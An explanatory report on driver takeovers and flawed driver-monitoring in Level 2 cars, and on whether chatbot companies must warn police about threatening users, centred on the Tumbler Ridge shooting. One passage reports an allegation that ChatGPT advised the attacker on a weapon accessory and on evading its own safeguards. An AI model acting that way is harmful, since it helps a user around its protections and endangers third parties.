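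An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and list one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a few very high values, about 8% of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds, and about 1.2% would miss a 10-second deadline, or about 12,000 in a million handovers.

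A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second. Suppose it asks the driver to take control 10 seconds before it reaches a closed lane, and keeps its speed until the driver responds.

| Driver takes over after | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 83 m | 194 m |
| 7 seconds | 194 m | 83 m |
| 10 seconds | 278 m | None |

Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 55 metres on a dry road. The driver who takes over after 7 seconds can still stop, but has only about one second to decide to brake.

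### Hands on the wheel

Drivers grab the wheel partly by reflex, and Liang and colleagues note that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations. They therefore count a takeover as complete only when the driver first acts deliberately, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

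Even then, the driver may not understand what is happening. Someone who looks up from a film has to work out how fast the traffic ahead is moving, whether the next lane is free and why they need to take over. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under pressure responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard, so a short takeover time can be a bad sign.

Wang and Zhou studied what happens after the takeover, using recordings of 364 drivers with Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. The researchers calculated the *time to collision*, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers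 braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

This shows that the greatest danger often comes just after the human takes control. It doesn't necessarily mean that the drivers made things worse. The gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, and many drivers had probably stepped in because they saw the danger growing. A car's log showing that the driver was in control at impact is therefore poor evidence on its own that the driver caused the crash.

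### Watching a car that rarely makes mistakes

Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed the same drivers over time to see whether their attention faded in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. After a month, drivers whose Volvos could steer for them were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The exact figure is uncertain because the trial had only 20 volunteers, and only some of them had this system.

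Warnings change what drivers do, but not always in the way their designers hoped. In another month-long IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot. After the first week, the number of escalated warnings fell by nearly two-thirds because drivers had learned to respond to the first reminder. But they also looked away from the road more as they learned how the reminders worked.

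NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the same weakness in a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for 10 seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

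These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so the review is strong evidence that a driver can pass an attention check without paying attention. Because it covers only crashes, it can't show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive or how many crashes attentive ones prevent.

In another 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed within five seconds. Drivers can't be expected to respond to a handover they don't know about. They can also assume the car is driving itself when it isn't. Kyle Shanahan, who coaches the San Francisco 49ers football team, told reporters in August 2026 that he had made this mistake in his Tesla and had bent down to pick up his phone. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, the car veered into oncoming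 traffic.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring of drivers with few limits on where they could use the system. If a driver turned the wheel slightly to correct Autopilot, the automatic steering resisted and then switched off. The rival systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves, so drivers could steer without losing the assistance.

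### After the 2023 recall

Tesla's 2023 recall was meant to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (nearly 99%) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). If drivers are still inattentive, missing updates are unlikely to be the main reason.

Tesla's recall fix may be too weak. When NHTSA opened its investigation into the recall, it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update, which drivers could then easily reverse (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference from the old software in when the warnings began (PropertyCasualty360, *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, 2024).

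More recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare that impaired the cameras' view. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the reduced visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In such conditions, the driver is the only safeguard and has to notice both the hazard and the system's failure to detect it.

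Some drivers are in no state to notice the car's request. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he also asked whether NHTSA had tested what happens when drivers try to defeat the camera by covering it or wearing sunglasses or hats. Videos posted online can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is.

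It is also hard to learn much from the public crash records. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points to redactions in the federal records of those crashes. A report that a system was engaged doesn't show that the system caused the crash, and the redactions make it harder for outsiders to check whether it did.

### A camera that watches the driver

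Many cars used to check attention only by sensing whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, which a driver can do while reading a text message. Newer systems point a camera at the driver, and software uses the position of the head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking. The driver is supposed to be monitoring the car, so if the system doesn't notice that the driver has stopped paying attention, there may be nobody watching the road.

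This seems to have happened in two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the car displayed a warning, usually with a chime, when its camera detected that the driver had looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight. If the driver still didn't look back, the warnings became more urgent and the car eventually braked. But a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 could spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

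In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen, only glancing at the road, and hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph. Another driver had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. In Philadelphia, the Ford hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. When investigators tested the system with a phone held in the driver's line of sight, the camera couldn't distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. Ford had not designed the system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness either.

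Neither the cars nor their drivers braked before impact. Police charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday. The driver is to blame for driving drunk, but Ford is responsible for a timer that a fifth of a second could reset. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. NTSB wants NHTSA to require that cars be able to notify their makers of such crashes.

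NTSB also doubts that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. It cites an IIHS study that found no lower crash rate in older Nissan and BMW models with these systems than in similar cars with only features such as collision warnings and automatic braking. This finding weakens an argument made for Tesla in the *Benavides* appeal, that holding carmakers liable could discourage life-saving driver assistance. There is good evidence that automatic braking saves lives, but carmakers could sell it without automated steering.

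The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring cars to watch their drivers. Popa (2026) reports in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* that new rules putting a camera in front of the driver took effect in July 2026. The requirement had applied to newly approved models since July 2024 and now covers all new cars, even those that can't steer themselves. Under the EU's technical standard, the car must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or more than 6 seconds at lower speeds.

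At 100 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in 3.5 seconds and 139 metres in the 5 seconds that Ford allowed. The earlier warning should help drivers looking at their phones. But it will also sound more often for people who are only checking the satnav, and drivers may come to ignore it, as nurses do with alarms that rarely matter. Like Ford's camera, the system measures where drivers look, not whether they are thinking about the road.

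### A driver who pressed the accelerator

Sometimes the human overrides a system that is working. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on (Fortune, 2026).

He was partly right. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, found that he had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy.

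The crash is a warning against blaming the software whenever it was switched on shortly before an accident. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it isn't yet clear why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have done it deliberately, or he may have mistaken it for the brake, in which case he would deserve much less blame. Either way, a faster alert or a longer takeover period would probably not have helped, because the car hadn't prompted him to do anything.

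### Is a 10-second window fair?

The UN's lane-keeping rule gives drivers at least ten seconds to take back control. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average across 129 studies, but almost all of these used simulators, where people behave differently, and only 5 used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to react. But they also usually expect something to happen, which may make them faster, and those who took over a second time were about a second faster than the first time. Some studies also left out people who never responded, which makes the average look better than it should. And an hour-long experiment can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months of uneventful driving.

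Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in real cars, based on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These were probably test drivers who were waiting for something to go wrong, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would respond. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulator studies may correctly identify what slows drivers even if the times they measure are inaccurate. We can therefore be more confident that holding a phone delays a takeover than that the delay is exactly 1.33 seconds.

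Earlier reviews considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take back control, and about 10 seconds adequate. Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable minimum for car design, but it is less suitable as a test of whether a driver was careless, especially where a driver who misses the deadline also loses legal protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't establish a safe amount of time, because crashes may come from rare, extremely slow responses.

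Giving drivers more time to take over only partly solves the problem, because if the request comes too early, they may take it for a false alarm or put off responding. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. For example, the car could ask earlier if the camera detects a tablet in the driver's hands. But the prediction may be wrong, and it doesn't help in a sudden failure.

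A fairer rule would keep 10 seconds as the minimum, add time where possible for a driver who seems likely to be slow, and treat a missed deadline as a reason to investigate rather than proof of fault. If the car kept the camera's recording, investigators might learn whether the driver had ignored the request or was still trying to make sense of the road.

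## Does detecting a threat create a duty to warn?

A *duty to warn* is a legal duty to tell a threatened person or the authorities about a known danger. In most of Canada and the United States, a person who learns that a stranger is in danger usually has no duty to warn them. The main exceptions depend on a relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. Chatbot companies sometimes find messages in which a user describes killing people, and it is legally unsettled whether they then have a duty to warn. The leading dispute concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

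### What OpenAI did about the account

OpenAI doesn't dispute the outline of what happened. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that an automated system had detected the future attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the messages described gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

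On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported the account to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

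Other claims are still allegations. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety (MobileSyrup, 2026).

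The decision not to report seems to have depended largely on the word "imminent". The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so even if the reviewers had known that this user would one day attack a school, they would have had no reason to call the police in June under a rule that required imminent violence.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and staff can report a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. That doesn't prove the original decision was careless, since a company can improve a policy that was reasonable at the time. OpenAI's public notice of April 2026 still limits reports to an "imminent and credible risk", so the company must now be using "imminent" more loosely.

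O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting. OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence to see which ones it would now report. This would have been a much smaller task than searching everyone's conversations, and it might have identified this account.

### *Tarasoff* and the rules that followed

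The plaintiffs' main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

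The court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps, depending on the circumstances. Confidentiality does not remove this duty, because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

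California's legislature later narrowed this duty. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a psychotherapist can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The psychotherapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Section 56.10(c)(19) permits a psychotherapist to disclose confidential information to prevent a serious and imminent threat to a reasonably foreseeable victim.

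Unlike OpenAI's 2025 threshold, Section 43.92 doesn't require the violence to be imminent. A Californian therapist could therefore be liable for ignoring a patient's serious threat to kill a particular person, even if the patient planned to do it next year.

The requirement of an identifiable victim could be a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a boy who lived nearby. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn about a nonspecific threat to nonspecific victims. The plaintiffs can distinguish their case from *Thompson* if the messages from June 2025 named the school or people in it, but this will be much harder if the messages contained only general shooting scenarios.

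A court would also have to decide whether an AI company resembles a therapist. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Lior that AI companies could owe a narrow duty, modelled on *Tarasoff* and decided case by case. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because people tell chatbots things they would tell few other people, and OpenAI employed trained staff whose job included deciding whether this user was dangerous enough to report.

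But a therapist meets the patient, can ask what a remark meant and has accepted responsibility for the patient's care, whereas an OpenAI reviewer reads messages from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. Californian courts generally require someone to protect a victim from a dangerous person only if they have a special relationship with one of the two. Finding such a relationship in an ordinary customer account would be a considerable step. The plaintiffs' better argument is that the relationship changed when OpenAI's staff studied this user's messages to decide whether she might kill someone.

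### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, trauma support, and the demolition and replacement of the school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. The headings of the suit's eight claims are identical to the first eight in an earlier suit by the educational assistant's family. The growing number of suits is therefore not evidence that more lawyers have independently reached the same conclusion.

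Two of the claims bear directly on the duty to warn.

| | Failure to warn the police | Negligent undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| What the province alleges | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI's leaders declined | OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and reporting threats, then did it carelessly |
| Where the duty would come from | An extension of *Tarasoff* to AI companies | OpenAI's own promise |
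| Main difficulty | No court has applied this duty to an AI company | The police or the public may never have relied on the promise |

The second claim is based on the idea that someone who volunteers for a protective task must do it with reasonable care. A neighbour who offers to watch the children in a swimming pool can't wander off, even though he didn't have to offer. Under the general American rule, the province would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the danger, that OpenAI had taken over a duty somebody else owed to the victims, or that the harm happened because someone relied on OpenAI.

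All of these look difficult. The police in Tumbler Ridge probably did not rely on OpenAI to watch for school shooters, and they still had their own duties. Banning the account without reporting it left the town in roughly the same danger as if OpenAI had never looked. The claim's advantage is that it doesn't require a judge to treat a software company as a therapist.

For either claim, the province must also prove that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to take weapons from someone who may be dangerous, so a report in June 2025 could have led to more than a conversation. But in *Tarasoff* the police spoke to Poddar and then released him. The province will need evidence of what officers would have found and could have done, including whether guns were in the house at the time.

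The type of loss the province is claiming is another obstacle to its case. Governments often can't recover the ordinary cost of emergency services from whoever made them necessary. British Columbia has special laws for recovering public money from tobacco and opioid companies, but it isn't relying on such a law here. Sharma infers that the province calls its costs "extraordinary, non-recurring" to get around this problem. The families don't face the same problem because they are claiming for deaths and injuries. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, also considers the province's legal theory new and its obstacles real.

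The suit includes claims that don't depend on a duty to warn, such as that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI negligently let a banned user return. Mother Jones has reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT advised the attacker on a weapon accessory and on getting around its own safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI seems to have helped make the attack possible rather than just learned of a threat, and the plaintiffs might win without any new law on warnings.

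No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the police. In September the company asked a U.S. court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Moving the suits could also change which law applies, because *Tarasoff* doesn't bind Canadian courts. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plan to kill sex workers in a particular part of Vancouver. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. But it was deciding when a professional may break a confidence, and allowing disclosure is easier to justify than requiring a company to disclose.

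In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations on 8 December, apart from narrow redactions and exchanges about making weapons, which the parties must handle separately. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This American law restricts companies from disclosing customers' communications, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. If it doesn't cover chatbots, a company has one less reason to stay silent about a danger that is serious but not yet an emergency. But Corley was deciding what to unseal, so her ruling doesn't settle whether a company may disclose conversations to warn of such a danger.

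Outsiders have had trouble obtaining the evidence, as the *Benavides* plaintiffs did with Tesla. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI refused to share the conversations with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The Canadian Press reported in October that the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. The conversations should help show whether the reviewers in June 2025 were looking at a plan, a fantasy or something they couldn't reasonably classify.

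### Two users whom Anthropic reported

Anthropic told the police about a user in San Francisco in August 2026. The man had allegedly claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking. The police did not detain or charge him, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

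The lack of a charge doesn't mean Anthropic was wrong to report him. He had mentioned a rifle and a particular person, and an officer could ask him about it face to face, which no reviewer at Anthropic could do. But the company was judging a threat to its own chief executive, and staff might understandably act faster for a colleague than for a stranger in another country. A fair policy would use the same threshold for both, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company does this.

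In the second case, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee reviewed it, and the company told the police, who arrested her in September. Prosecutors can seek up to 15 years in prison for making a written threat of violence. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

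She may have meant it, and keeping quiet about a named target and a method would be hard to defend. But protecting the sheriff's office didn't necessarily require prosecuting her for what she wrote. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats apply only if the writer sent the threat to someone else or someone else could see it. Whether words typed only to an AI count is a separate legal question. They propose that a judge should have to approve using a reported conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime.

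Neither case shows how often reports are right, because the public hears mainly about reports that lead to an arrest or a news story. The San Francisco report may have troubled a harmless man and the Florida report may have prevented a shooting, but nobody knows for sure. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that companies mostly do not publish how many users they report or how often those reports are mistaken.

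### What six companies disclose about reporting users

Cheon and colleagues asked when a company is justified in reporting a private conversation to authorities who haven't requested it, and to what extent users can find out when a company would do so. In October 2026 they collected public documents, such as privacy policies and safety notices, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them.

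Cheon and colleagues started from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the norms of the setting in which a person shares information still apply when it is passed on. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell an employer. Cheon and colleagues assume that people write to a chatbot to get an answer, so a company that sends their words to the police must justify doing so. They then drew up eight criteria, based partly on American rules about when doctors, therapists and communications companies may disclose confidential information to prevent harm.

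A referral can't be justified unless it meets every "required" criterion. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance. A "recommended" criterion adds protection but isn't essential.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
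| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| An identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A human decision based on facts in the conversation, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI states that people decide, and no company publishes the deciding factors |
| Police for threats to others, other help for self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
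| Only the necessary information handed over, with its types disclosed | Required | Only Microsoft states a limit on the amount |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for governments | Not assessed |
| Notice of criteria and procedure in advance, and telling the user afterwards | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure, and no company promises to tell the user afterwards |

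OpenAI ranks best only if its safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy. The notice limits reports to threats against other people, while the privacy policy also lets OpenAI share information with governments to protect its "rights or property". Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the notice because it deals specifically with reports to the police. If the privacy policy takes priority, no company has narrowed its reports to serious and imminent harm. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

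Anthropic, which made both reports described above, discloses less about its criteria than OpenAI does. Its privacy policy covers serious harm to any person or to property, and its terms give it sole discretion. An employee reviewed the Florida conversation, but the company's documents do not promise that an employee will always do so. A user could not tell from these documents what kind of message leads to a call to the police.

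Three of the study's authors scored the documents. Their agreement on 41 of the 48 final judgments shows that they applied their criteria fairly consistently, but doesn't show that the criteria are right. A company may also behave better or worse than its policies suggest. But the finding that no company publishes the facts that decide a report doesn't depend on the document rankings.

Their proposal would normally require a threat to be imminent. It would allow an exception if the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, and a human has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. The company could then report the user without knowing the target or the date. This seems better than waiting for a date or reporting every violent fantasy. The exception is especially relevant to Tumbler Ridge, though whether it would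 have covered the messages of June 2025 depends on what they contained.

### Why companies treat suicide differently

In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it was not reporting self-harm cases to law enforcement. It can instead alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen. A suicidal person can be in greater danger than anyone mentioned in a vague threat, but because that person is the user, the company can speak to them directly without tipping off an attacker.

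Californian law makes a similar distinction. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a state appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not warned a young woman's parents that she was suicidal. The psychiatrist could still be liable for treating her carelessly. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, so the police often have no offence to investigate.

Sending the police can make a suicidal crisis worse. In *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), people with experience of such crises said that emergency intervention can be frightening or dangerous, particularly for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some avoid helplines because they fear being confined to a psychiatric hospital. Users may hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot for the same reason.

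Suicide is also very hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If police visited all hundred, they would mostly reach people who were not about to die, though many might still need help.

There should be exceptions. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance, whether or not they want one. Cheon and colleagues accept that emergency services may be the right people to alert when they can reduce the risk. Staff also have to notice when a threat of suicide is also a threat to others. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself after killing eight people. If a user talks about dying, hates their classmates and has a gun, a reviewer shouldn't treat the case as self-harm alone.

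### Should the law require a report?

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, asking them to prevent chatbots from facilitating gun violence. The prosecutors want the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" if a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user then claims to be role-playing (ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026)).

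The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others. OpenAI says in its notice that it notifies law enforcement of imminent and credible risks, but the company can rewrite this promise whenever it likes, and a family in another country has no say in it. The Tumbler Ridge families also have a strong answer to the privacy objection, because OpenAI's staff had already read the messages by the time the company decided not to call the police. Staying silent preserved some of the user's privacy but left the people in danger with no chance to protect themselves.

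A legal threshold would at least be the same for every company. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national one. Emily Laidlaw, research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks companies should report real safety concerns even if the threat isn't imminent. But she also warns that police couldn't handle a report of every suspicion, and thinks a legal standard might not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). If so, such a law would not have changed what happened in June 2025.

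Civil-liberties lawyers worry most about requiring companies to search for threats. Jenin Younes, one such lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", but also found it hard to dismiss the risk that AI helps people commit mass killings. In the same article, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said current models can't reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. Police could therefore question a novelist who was using a model to plan a fictional murder.

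In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues against regulating chatbots by reviving an earlier Canadian bill. He says a conversation with a chatbot is much more like a private message than a social media post, and the bill exempted private messages and generally did not require companies to search for harmful content. He also notes that critics of an even earlier proposal, from 2021, feared that monitoring and rapid reporting to the police would lead companies to report too much lawful speech. Geist would start with a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

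Surveillance may also stop people from asking for help. Cheon and colleagues cite a study that found fewer visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013. The study supports this worry only indirectly, since reading an encyclopedia is very different from confiding in a chatbot.

These objections are much stronger against a duty to search than against a duty to act on what a reviewer has already found. A narrow law could require a report only when a trained person has concluded that a user seriously intends to kill and the conversation identifies a target or shows concrete preparations. The novelist would rarely meet that test. A company could still avoid the duty by reading less, so the law would also have to deal with companies that choose not to look. (Evidence from therapists' duties to warn, and from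 mandatory reports of child abuse images, bears on how companies might respond.)

Canada's government has proposed a different approach in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, operators of large AI chatbots would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot incites violence or encourages acts that could cause death or serious injury. They would also have to publish a safety plan and take emergency measures in crisis situations. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

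"Emergency measures" could include calling the police, but Torys notes that many details would depend on regulations not yet drafted. The chatbot duties it describes mainly cover what the chatbot communicates, and a company could meet those without telling anyone about a dangerous user. When Torys published its summary on 12 June, the bill had passed only its first reading in the House of Commons. It still needed two more readings there and three in the Senate, so it did not yet require any company to report anyone.

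## How an AI should escalate an ambiguous finding

If a law required companies to report serious threats, they would still have to decide which conversations contain one. That is hard because, as with heart monitors, even an excellent detector of a rare danger raises mostly false alerts. A human reviewer can remove many of the false alerts, but not all.

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning violence. The company's detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it catches nearly all 10 and wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000. A human reviewer then reads every flagged conversation and passes on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

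| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the detector | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After the reviewer | about 9 | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |

Bayes' rule gives the same result and is easier to apply to a single case. It starts with the odds that the danger is real and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the evidence turns up when the danger is real than when it isn't. The odds here start at one to a million. A flag from the detector multiplies them by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), which brings them to about 1 to 1,000. The reviewer's decision to pass the case on multiplies them by another 90, which brings them to about 1 to 11.

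This assumes that the reviewer and the detector make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same joke because neither knows the people involved, the reviewer adds much less than a factor of 90.

### Alerts from school accounts

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what students write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, found that Gaggle sent the Lawrence, Kansas, school district more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

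If about a third of the alerts were worth attention, the software did far better than the one in 1,000 above, probably mainly because it also looks for much more common problems, such as bullying and self-harm. An alert can also deserve a counsellor's time without involving a planned shooting. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but we can't tell from the figures how many it missed. According to Lurye, companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only when a school keeps its own count.

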